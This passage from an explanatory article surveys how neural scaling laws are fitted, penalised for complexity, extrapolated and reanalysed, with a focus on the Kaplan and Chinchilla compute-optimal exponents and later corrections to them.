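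Boué used the formula to draw animals and reproduce a voice recording. The constant must have about 2,400 decimal digits to fit 1,000 points with eight binary digits each. He also fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, with a constant of about 230 digits. After the 95th day, the formula produced random values.

Boué concludes that the number of constants in a formula is a poor measure of its simplicity, since a constant with 2,400 digits is not simple. This is more convincing than Marginal Revolution's conclusion that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is wrong. An ordinary scaling-law constant, quoted to three digits, holds about 10 bits, so five hold about 50, far too few to store the losses of 400 training runs. Counting constants is therefore an acceptable rough guide for ordinary scaling laws, but not for formulas that change drastically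 when a digit far past the decimal point changes.

### Penalties for complexity

Statisticians have several ways of weighing a formula's fit against its flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a charge for each constant to a measure of misfit:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln P

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln P

Here k is the number of fitted constants, n is the number of measurements, and P is the probability (or probability density) that the best fit gives to the data. Lower scores are better. AIC estimates how well the formula would predict new data of the same kind. BIC approximates the probability of the data, averaged over all plausible values of the constants instead of only the best ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, an extra constant fitted to 100 runs must reduce the mean squared error by about 2 per cent to improve the AIC, and by about 4.5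 per cent to improve the BIC.

Both criteria would penalize Boué's formula for only one constant. Minimum description length avoids this mistake by counting the bits needed to write down the formula, its constants and the remaining errors. It prefers the formula with the smallest total. Boué's constant for 1,000 points takes 8,000 bits, as many as listing the points to the same precision, so the formula doesn't shorten the description.

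Description length can also distinguish between formulas with the same number of constants. *A Tutorial on Fisher Information* (2017) explains how to measure a model's complexity in this framework using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a constant alters the probabilities of the data. A formula that can produce many distinguishable patterns receives a larger complexity penalty than one whose patterns all look alike.

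A simple formula can still be wrong. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025) cites successes with very complex models in protein folding and climate forecasting, and concludes that complex models are sometimes essential to scientific progress. Researchers use a complexity penalty to avoid mistaking noise for structure, but they cannot use it to learn how simple the world is.

These penalties also don't solve the problem of extrapolation. The power law x^(−k) and the logarithm 1 − k·ln x each have one constant, so AIC and BIC penalize them equally. The choice between them depends on differences of less than 0.7 per cent, even though their forecasts for a million have opposite signs.

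### Forecasts of larger runs

Predicting held-out runs is a harder test only if those runs lie outside the fitted range. If a researcher set aside a random fifth of the runs between x = 1 and x = 10, all three formulas would predict them well. At x = 1,000, however, the formulas predict 0.50, 0.38 and 0.60, so one measurement accurate to within 5 per cent would rule out at least two of them.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The forecast closely matched the final loss, which OpenAI measured on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

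A correct forecast over a factor of 10,000 is good evidence that a power law with a floor described OpenAI's training method over that range. It is much weaker evidence about the exponent, which OpenAI did not publish, or about other companies' methods. OpenAI published the forecast only after it knew the result, so outsiders cannot check whether it made other forecasts that failed.

### Near-optimal fits

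Very different constants can make the same formula fit a series of training runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei studied this problem in the standard method for fitting Hoffmann and colleagues' five-constant formula.

The method compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and adds up the errors, giving less weight to large errors than ordinary least squares would. A program starts from a guess at the constants and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the total error. This search can get stuck at constants that no small step improves, even though a better fit exists elsewhere. Researchers therefore repeat it from a grid of starting guesses, 4,500 in the original grid, and keep the best result.

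This procedure does not show how far the best result is from the true minimum. It also returns only one set of constants, even if many others fit almost as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call the existence of many near-equal fits the Rashomon effect, a term the statistician Leo Breiman borrowed from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

They replaced the usual search with one that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

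1. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss of each measured run, or leave it unchanged.
2. They choose a range of values for each constant. Together these ranges form a "box" of possible fits. Setting all the constants to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction in the box for each run, and setting them to their highest values gives the highest.
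3. They compare these predictions with the measurements. If the predictions for a run lie between 2.10 and 2.20 and the measured loss is 2.30, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 0.10. Adding up such unavoidable errors gives a lower limit on the total error of any fit in the box.
4. They discard the box if this limit is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise they cut the box in two and examine each half.
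5. They stop when no remaining box could contain a fit that beats the current best by more than a chosen tolerance.

The guarantee covers only constants within the starting box. Mlodozeniec and Frei make this box larger than the range used in the standard method. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all near-optimal fits.

In their clearest demonstration, they generated ten artificial losses for training runs with between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, added random errors of about 2 per cent, and fitted a power law with a floor. Two of the fits had total errors that differed by less than 0.12 per cent, and both were certified to be within 1 per cent of the optimum. Yet at 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Across all fits within 1 per cent of the optimum, the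 predicted loss at that scale ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. The true curve consists of two power laws, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33, that meet at 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, and it has no floor. Their formula for it gives a loss of about 0.045 at 300 times the largest compute, well below the range of forecasts. So if the functional form is wrong, every near-optimal fit can give a forecast that is far from the true value.

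They also examined four sets of real training runs:

| Source of the runs | Number of runs fitted | Largest compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study | 123 | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Apple's study of test performance | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² |
| The Marin Project's Delphi | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

For each set, they applied the standard method with 3,125 starting guesses, close to the original number. They then looked for other constants that fitted at least as well, and kept those that gave the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest compute. These extremes produced the 14- to 146-fold differences in predicted compute.

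These figures measure the uncertainty of the standard method, which differs slightly from the uncertainty in the data. The standard fits had total errors between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum, so some of the alternatives were better fits. Using more starting guesses generally narrowed the range, though not always. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 guesses found a better fit than the grid of 3,125. However, the full ranges could be wider, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme curves by ordinary local search. Certifying the ranges for five constants at such small tolerances would have taken more computing than they had.

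A published law with a single set of constants hides all of this, because readers see only one curve close to the data and one forecast. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods return a single estimate, and proposes a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible curves. Confidence intervals help only if the fitting program finds a good fit each time it repeats the analysis. In the Chinchilla study, the program stopped too early, which made the published intervals implausibly narrow.

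Larger runs can rule out many of the competing curves. To check its forecasts, the Marin Project trained seven more Delphi models with up to about 300 times the compute of the runs used for fitting. Repeating small runs would take less compute but would not remove the trade-off between the floor and the exponent.

### Broken power laws

Some results do not follow any of the simple formulas. In double descent, for example, a network's error falls as scale increases, then rises, then falls again. A power law with a floor can only keep falling. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula that astrophysicists already used:

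y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the bracketed factors for i = 1 to n. Each factor adds a break, a smooth bend between two sections that are roughly straight on logarithmic axes. The constant dᵢ sets where the bend occurs, cᵢ sets how much the slope changes, and fᵢ sets how gradual the bend is. Well below d₁, the first factor is close to 1, and the part of y above the limit a has a slope of −c₀. Well above d₁, the factor is close to (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so that slope becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The formula has three constants plus three for each break, which makes six with one break and nine with two.

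Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four simpler ones to results at smaller scales, then measured how well each predicted results at larger scales. The broken power law gave the best forecasts on 69 per cent of image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks. No other formula was best on more than 14 per cent of the image tasks or 10 per cent of the language tasks. For one network recognising bird species, the broken power law's typical error was about 1.2 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for the next best formula and 6.9 per cent for a plain power law. Most of the published plots cover the region around a single break.

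The obvious objection is that after any failed forecast, a researcher can make the formula fit again by adding a break just beyond the old data. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve in one variable, so unless the number of breaks is limited, almost nothing except a sudden jump could contradict it.

The formula does rule out some results if the number of breaks is fixed in advance. A curve with one break can change direction at most once, so it cannot produce double descent. Beyond the last break, y minus its limit a must approach a straight line on logarithmic axes. To make a testable claim, a researcher would have to specify the number of breaks and the scale up to which no new break will appear.

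*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, May 2026) makes the formula even more flexible by extending it to several quantities that vary together, such as the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of training steps. It also adds terms for overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones, and for settings such as the learning rate that do harm when they are too high. Counting the terms gives 25 constants for three quantities before any break, not including those for the learning rate and similar settings. A break that involves all three quantities adds another five. Researchers can leave out terms they do not need.

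This formula gave the best forecasts on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs, its typical error on the held-out losses was about 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the standard five-constant formula.

Two points count against the charge that Caballero and colleagues' formula forecasts well only because it is flexible. First, they recommend choosing the number of breaks by setting aside some of the observed points, so the held-out results at larger scales play no part in the choice. Second, they compared the formula with three simpler versions of it. They proved that, with enough breaks, each version can approximate any positive continuous function over a limited range, like the full formula. The full formula still gave better forecasts on most tasks, so the arrangement of its terms must account for part of its success.

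The tests were still less demanding than a forecast made before a run, because most of the data came from existing studies and the formula includes terms for kinds of behaviour that researchers already knew about. Caballero and colleagues also simulated training results without noise and found that the formula could forecast past a break only if the fitted points came close enough to it, so better measurements would not remove this limit. Success near known breaks is therefore little help in predicting a distant break that has left no trace in the data.

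### Automated searches for scaling laws

Computers can now search for a formula's form as well as its constants. In symbolic regression, a program builds candidate formulas from operations such as addition and division, keeps the ones that fit best, and changes or combines them to make new ones.

An automated search for a formula may find one that fits the data closely but is wrong. A 2009 example on Andrew Gelman's blog used 40 points generated from y = √(x₁² + x₂²), the length of the longest side of a right-angled triangle. The search returned eleven formulas of increasing length, including approximations such as 0.43x₁ + 0.91x₂ and several complicated fractions, but not the true formula.

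Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*, used a language model to guide a search of this kind. They gave complicated formulas a lower prior probability, meaning the probability before seeing the data. This works like a penalty on description length, since a less probable formula takes more bits to specify. They applied the method to scores from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and ran 3,840 populations of 200 candidate formulas for seven hours. The search produced this law:

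score = A/(training steps/B)^(number of examples) + E

The number of examples is the number of solved examples included in the question. On held-out scores from the same collection, the new formula had a mean squared error of 0.03598, compared with 0.03610 for a version of the Chinchilla formula. The stated uncertainty of each figure is more than 20 times the difference, so the two formulas performed equally well. Grayeli and colleagues point out that the new formula needs three constants instead of five.

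But the new formula makes an implausible prediction for questions that include no examples. The exponent is then zero, so the predicted score is A + E for every model, however long it was trained. The held-out test did not expose this because it measured only the average error over a mixture of questions. Checking a formula's predictions in special cases takes a minute and can reveal more than a slight improvement in fit.

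The populations contained 768,000 candidate formulas at any one time, and the search kept replacing them. Automated search therefore makes the look-elsewhere effect far larger than a person working by hand could. One advantage over human search is that a program can keep a complete record of every formula it tried.

AI agents, language models that can run programs and carry out multi-step tasks, now do this work with much more freedom. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight agent systems on 30 collections of past training results. They started with 127 collections, narrowed them to 60 in which the cost of experiments varied enough, and kept those on which a standard power law reached an R² of at most 0.8.

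Each agent had up to an hour to find a formula that would predict hidden results from larger runs. In the passive setting, it received all the smaller-scale results at the start. In the active setting, it saw only a list of experiments and the resources each required, usually measured in training compute, and had to decide which results to request and when to stop. There was no limit on the total resources it could use. An R² below zero means that the formula predicted the hidden results worse than their average would have.

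| System | Median R², all results given | Median R², results bought | Median share of total cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% |
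| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% |
| Standard power law, all results | 0.455 | – | 100% |

When given all the results, every system did much better than the standard power law. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, though, because Meng and colleagues had kept only tasks on which that law did poorly. When the agents had to buy their data, the share of attempts that scored zero or below, or produced no score, rose from 11 to 32 per cent.

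Agents did worse in the active setting because of the results they bought. In the 67 active attempts in which an agent bought every result, it did about as well as in the passive setting. Most agents preferred cheap experiments, which are usually small, and small experiments often cannot distinguish between formulas that diverge at larger scale. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro studied four groups of networks in detail, bought only two small-scale results for each of 14 others, and assumed that one exponent applied to all of them. Its R² was −10.8, and those 14 groups accounted for 96 per cent of the squared error. A few larger runs in those groups could have tested the assumption.

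Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted the standard power law to experiments chosen by fixed rules. Using 2 per cent of the total compute budget, they got a median R² of −1.46 when they chose the experiments that needed the least compute in each group, and about zero when they sampled across each group's range of compute. Both fits were poor, but the difference supports spreading experiments over a wide range of scales.

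The results also varied between repeats, with R² changing sign on 20 to 47 per cent of the tasks, depending on the system. Each system tried each task three times in each setting, so each task received up to 48 submitted laws, plus any that the agents tried and dropped. The agents never saw the hidden results, so each law's score is a fair test of that law. But if a developer picked the law with the highest score, that score would partly reflect luck, and a fair test of that law would require another large run.

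## Reanalyses of the compute-optimal scaling law

The scaling law that researchers have re-examined most closely describes how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Teams in 2020 and 2022 gave very different answers, and later work traced most of the disagreement to specific choices of method.

### The best split of a compute budget

Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling a model's size on a fixed budget means halving its training tokens. The best size balances the formula's size penalty against its data penalty. Both teams described this size as a power law in the budget, with N proportional to C^a. The best number of tokens then grows as C^(1−a), and the ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^(1−2a).

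Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent a at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 0.5. If a is 0.73, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by about two-thirds each time compute rises tenfold. A single ratio, such as 20 tokens per parameter, can apply at every scale only if a is 0.5. In Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, the ratio stays between 20 and about 22 for models from 400 million to 10 trillion parameters.

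The exponent follows from the five-constant loss formula. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty shrinks and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where a small change in N alters the two by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying by N, gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

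N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

So a = β/(α+β), and model size and data should grow equally only if α and β are equal. If β is smaller than α, the data penalty shrinks more slowly than the size penalty, and a larger share of any new compute has to go to data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. Picking the best run at each level of compute gave 0.50, fitting a parabola to the runs at each of nine budgets gave 0.49, and fitting the formula gave 0.46. They considered the three results comparable.

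### Reproducing both answers

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), began with the 2020 method and changed it step by step until they reached the 2022 result. They analysed more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. The results for one collection, RefinedWeb, were as follows:

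| Method | Exponent a | Best size at Chinchilla's compute | Best tokens per parameter over the tested budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 method | 0.835 | 3 trillion | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.706 | 787 billion | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.602 | 292 billion | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 183 billion | 10 to 39 |
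| Settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 77 billion | 14 to 16 |

The other collection, OpenWebText2, gave almost the same sequence, from 0.864 to 0.518. The starting value is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 by correcting their first measurement, 0.88, for batch size, the number of tokens a network processes before each update of its weights.

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal result into a score for every item in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count this layer's compute, which is about 10 per cent of the total for the larger models in these experiments but about 90 per cent for the smallest. Small models therefore appeared to use much less compute than they did, so the estimated best model size was too small at low compute budgets and grew too fast as the budget increased.

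Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. For a small model on a small budget, that was more text than the whole run should have used, so the model had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warmup. As a result, the number of tokens that appeared best was too high at low budgets and hardly grew as budgets rose. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

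The third change was to match the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the 2020 study's error to not doing this, but the change moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. The final experiment used no decay and still gave an exponent of 0.497, so decay cannot be the main cause of the error.

With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues closed the remaining gap by tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one setting of the training algorithm separately for each model size.

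Porian and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the tuned settings but restoring the old way of counting compute and the long warmup. The exponent rose to 0.717, close to the published 0.73. An explanation that can be used to reproduce the old result has much better support than one that merely fits both numbers. The size of each step in the table is less certain, because the effect of a change may depend on which changes were made before it.

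One remaining objection is that Porian and colleagues' experiments were much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues', which included models with up to 16 billion parameters. However, a single larger run by Porian and colleagues, with 901 million parameters, reached the loss they had expected from their smaller ones. Another objection is that they tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They estimate from their tuning results that this choice had little effect.

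When Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each level of compute, the curves from their first and last experiments nearly coincided. The long warmup and large batches made the loss of small models too high, leaving a layer out of the compute count made their compute too low, and the two errors almost cancelled. A smooth curve of loss against compute can therefore look right even when the recommended model size is badly wrong.

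### The effect of counting parameters differently

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, obtained the exponent 0.73 with a shorter derivation. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embeddings from their parameter counts. Pearce and Song found that the total parameter count of Hoffmann and colleagues' models was approximately n + 47,491·n^(1/3), where n is the count without embeddings. Embeddings therefore make up half the total when n is 10 million, but only 1 per cent when n is 10 billion.

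Pearce and Song assumed that the five-constant formula was correct for total parameters, rewrote it in terms of n, and simulated 20 models covering the sizes in the 2020 study. A power law fitted to the best simulated models had an exponent of 0.74, or 0.78 with a later set of constants. They showed algebraically that the relation between n and compute is not a power law. It bends at around 10 million parameters and approaches the 2022 exponent at large sizes, so the 2020 exponent described only part of the curve. They then trained five networks with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they included embeddings and 0.74 when they excluded them.

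The two explanations only partly overlap. Pearce and Song did not examine warmup, whereas Porian and colleagues had to account for both warmup and the missing compute to get back to about 0.73. Different sets of causes can therefore produce nearly the same exponent, so reaching the right exponent does not show that an explanation is complete. The evidence for warmup is more direct because Porian and colleagues changed it and measured the effect.

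Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, studied which counting errors matter by altering the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and refitting the formula. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the constant A but left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding the same number to every count had a much larger effect, because it changes a small model's count by a greater proportion than a large model's. α rose from 0.20 when they subtracted about 40 million parameters to 0.48 when they added 40 million. Including or excluding embeddings has a similar effect.

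The parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues published differ from a standard calculation for all 50 models, by 3.6 to 15.2 per cent. But these errors are roughly proportional to model size, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays near 20 with either set of counts.

### The Chinchilla replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the formula fit that had given a = 0.46. The data were not public, so they extracted them from a figure in the original paper that showed each training run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five that had unusually high losses and very little training text.

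| Quantity | Published fit, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The new exponent agrees with those from the other two methods in the 2022 paper. At Gopher's compute, the published constants give an optimal model of 40 billion parameters, trained on 59 tokens per parameter. The refit gives 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. The old fit's ratio rises with compute, which is why Besiroglu and colleagues describe it as recommending about 70 tokens per parameter.

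The original result first looked suspicious because it was so precise. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an 80 per cent confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval, based on 240 runs, was about 50 times wider. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the original precision would take about 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

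Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the poor fit. The first was rounding. The original paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849. For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty 13 per cent too large. The rounded constants also put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 32 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

The second problem was that the fitting program stopped too soon. It averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program treated further improvements as negligible. It also stopped too soon each time it refitted a random sample of the data, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the confidence interval was far too narrow. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

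The correction strengthened the main conclusion of the 2022 paper, because all three methods now agree. However, many later analyses rely on the same data points recovered from the paper's figure. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which fits a new formula to five published sets of runs, notes that the original measurements were never released and uses the 245 recovered values. If the figure contained an error, it would affect all these analyses, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate sets of training runs.

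### The parabola method

The most widely used way of estimating the best split avoids the five-constant formula. It has three steps:

1. For each of several compute budgets, train models of different sizes, giving each one as much text as the budget allows.
2. Plot the loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
3. Fit a power law through the best sizes.

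Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this method can give a wrong answer even with noise-free data. They calculated losses from a known formula and applied the three steps. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and sizes from 1/16 to 16 times the best size, the predicted best number of tokens was 5.1 per cent too low. When the exponents differed by a factor of three, it was 23 per cent too low.

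The error comes from fitting a symmetric parabola to an asymmetric curve. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the size penalty falls exponentially at a rate set by α, and the data penalty rises exponentially at a rate set by β. If the two rates differ, one side of the curve is steeper, and the parabola's lowest point shifts towards the flatter side. Sampling a narrower range of sizes reduces the error. For the first pair of exponents, the error falls to 0.3 per cent when the sizes run from half the best size to twice it.

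The shift is by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent a is correct but the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters is wrong at every scale. The bias disappears when α equals β and the tested sizes are centred on the best one. The second condition is hard to meet because researchers do not know the best size beforehand. If they miss it by the same factor at every budget, only the ratio is wrong, but if the miss grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too.

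Czech and colleagues estimated how much compute a parabola fit would waste if used to plan Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. They recovered the data from Meta's published plot, and their parabola fit reproduced Meta's exponent for tokens, 0.537. It recommended about 60 per cent more tokens than a direct fit of the five-constant formula. Following it would waste an estimated 6.5 per cent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

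That estimate assumes the five-constant formula is right at several thousand times the compute of the fitted runs, where near-optimal fits can disagree widely. Nobody has trained the alternative model. The estimate is also weak evidence about the effect of the valley's unequal sides, because α and β are almost equal for Llama 3. Czech and colleagues simulated losses from the fitted Llama 3 formula, using a narrow range of model sizes that drifted away from the best one, and the parabola method wasted only 0.2 per cent. Most of the 6.5 per cent came from budgets at which Meta's tested sizes were badly off-centre or the valley was too shallow for its lowest point to be located. After Czech and colleagues removed those budgets, the two methods nearly agreed.

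They recommend a more stable way of fitting the formula directly. For any given α and β, a program can calculate the best E, A and B exactly, so it needs to search over only two numbers instead of five. On noise-free data, this method recovers all five constants almost perfectly.

### Missing details in published laws

Porian and colleagues could reconstruct the 2020 study because it reported its batch size and warmup. Many scaling-law studies report much less. Of the 51 papers in the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, 45 fitted a numerical law. Only 36 defined the variables in their equations, 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 provided their measurements or trained models. Most papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50.

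The survey includes a checklist in four parts:

- the formula, its variables and the reason for choosing it;
- the training runs, including the range of sizes, the data, the settings and the method of counting parameters and compute;
- the measurements taken from each run, and any that the researchers smoothed or left out;
- the fitting method, including its starting guesses and how the researchers tested the result.

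Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, who conducted the survey, also refitted three sets of runs to see how much such choices matter. In one test, the fitted law gave an optimal ratio below 18 tokens per parameter at large scale when they kept only runs with ratios of at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with ratios of at least 22. A researcher who expects a ratio of 20 and trains only models close to it may therefore find 20 even if the true optimum is different.

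In another test, they fitted the recovered Chinchilla data, starting the fitting program from the constants Hoffmann and colleagues had published. The program returned almost the same constants, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. A new fit that starts from a famous result can therefore appear to confirm it. Filling in the checklist would not prevent either mistake, but readers could see where to look for them.

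### Laws that appear only after tuning

Flawed methods can also hide a law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why many researchers have found scaling laws unreliable in small models. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, using many random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They then fitted the five-constant formula to the best result at each size and checked it on models with up to 268 million parameters.

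| Configurations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | Clear law, but weak forecasts |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need more tuning because fewer of their configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. With four attempts, the chance of at least one such result is about 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger, so differences in luck can easily hide the effect of size.

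A thorough search at this scale is feasible. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as about 1,000 runs with 34 million.

Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable law. This need not contradict Pearce and Song, who asked a different question. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a formula describes and predicts the loss. Its constants can absorb much of a change in counting, but when α and β shift, so does the recommended split. The same distinction applies to learning-rate decay, which cut Lourie and colleagues' forecasting error by 98 per cent, although Porian and colleagues had found that it hardly affects the best model size.

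A researcher could misuse this argument to blame any missing law on too little tuning. Lourie and colleagues have a partial safeguard that does not depend on the scaling law. Close to the best settings, the losses from a random search should follow a known statistical distribution, and if they do not, the search has probably missed the optimum. But they also treat the absence of a law as a likely sign of a fault in the settings, model or code, and on that view no result could count against the law. A stricter test would fix the amount of tuning in advance and accept a failure to find the law if the losses had passed the distribution check.

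Even a well-tuned law is reliable only over a limited range. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for the floor E. At large scale, comparing two architectures mostly means comparing these unreliable estimates of E.

### Near-equal growth and a changing ratio

The evidence still supports a smooth fall of loss with scale, at least for well-tuned models, and near-equal growth of model size and data for ordinary transformers trained on text. After the corrections, estimates of a lie between 0.49 and 0.52 in the Chinchilla refit, in Porian and colleagues' two collections and in Pearce and Song's small experiment. The evidence does not support Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 as a general exponent.

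The best model size and amount of training data do not grow at nearly equal rates for every kind of network or data. Porian and colleagues cite a model-size exponent of 0.35 for networks made only of MLP layers. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports that the best size for models trained on chemical formulas rose from about 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10¹⁵ operations to 700 million at 10¹⁹. Those two points imply an exponent of about 0.7 and a best ratio that falls from 80 tokens per parameter to 3.4. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) also found a falling ratio, between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations. Chemical data may differ from ordinary text, but a long warmup or poor tuning can produce the same pattern at such small compute budgets.

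The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can differ from Chinchilla's 20 even when the two grow at nearly the same rate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 on two newer collections of web text. This ratio changed little as compute rose and across methods of selecting documents, which supports a constant ratio within one training recipe.

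A different training task can instead raise the ratio of tokens to parameters. Diffusion language models learn to restore missing tokens throughout a text instead of always predicting the next one. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used the parabola method at nine budgets and projected that, with 1.1 × 10²³ operations, the best such model would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 per parameter. That budget is 110 times the largest one tested, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is far above 20.

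Researchers disagree about the effect of data quality. DeepSeek found that better data favour larger models and fewer tokens, and reported an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. Neither team has tested this by varying quality and repetition separately.

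Part of the variation comes from measuring data in tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) varied how much text each token covers and found that the best number of bytes per parameter stayed nearly constant, while the best number of tokens per parameter did not. If the best ratio were 80 bytes per parameter, a model whose tokens averaged four bytes would need 20 tokens per parameter, and one whose tokens averaged five would need 16.

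Parameters are an equally awkward unit for networks that apply the same layers several times, because each use requires compute but the weights count only once. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) therefore fits the best ratio separately for each architecture.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is also hard to measure because the loss changes little near it. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and Gopher's compute, halving the best model size and doubling its text raises the ratio from 18 to 74 but raises the loss by only 0.25 per cent. In the chemical experiments, 20 tokens per parameter always came within 1 per cent of the best loss, even though the best ratio changed more than twentyfold. Small differences in loss can still matter. In the Gopher example, a developer who used the best model size could match the half-size model's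 loss with about 16 per cent less compute.

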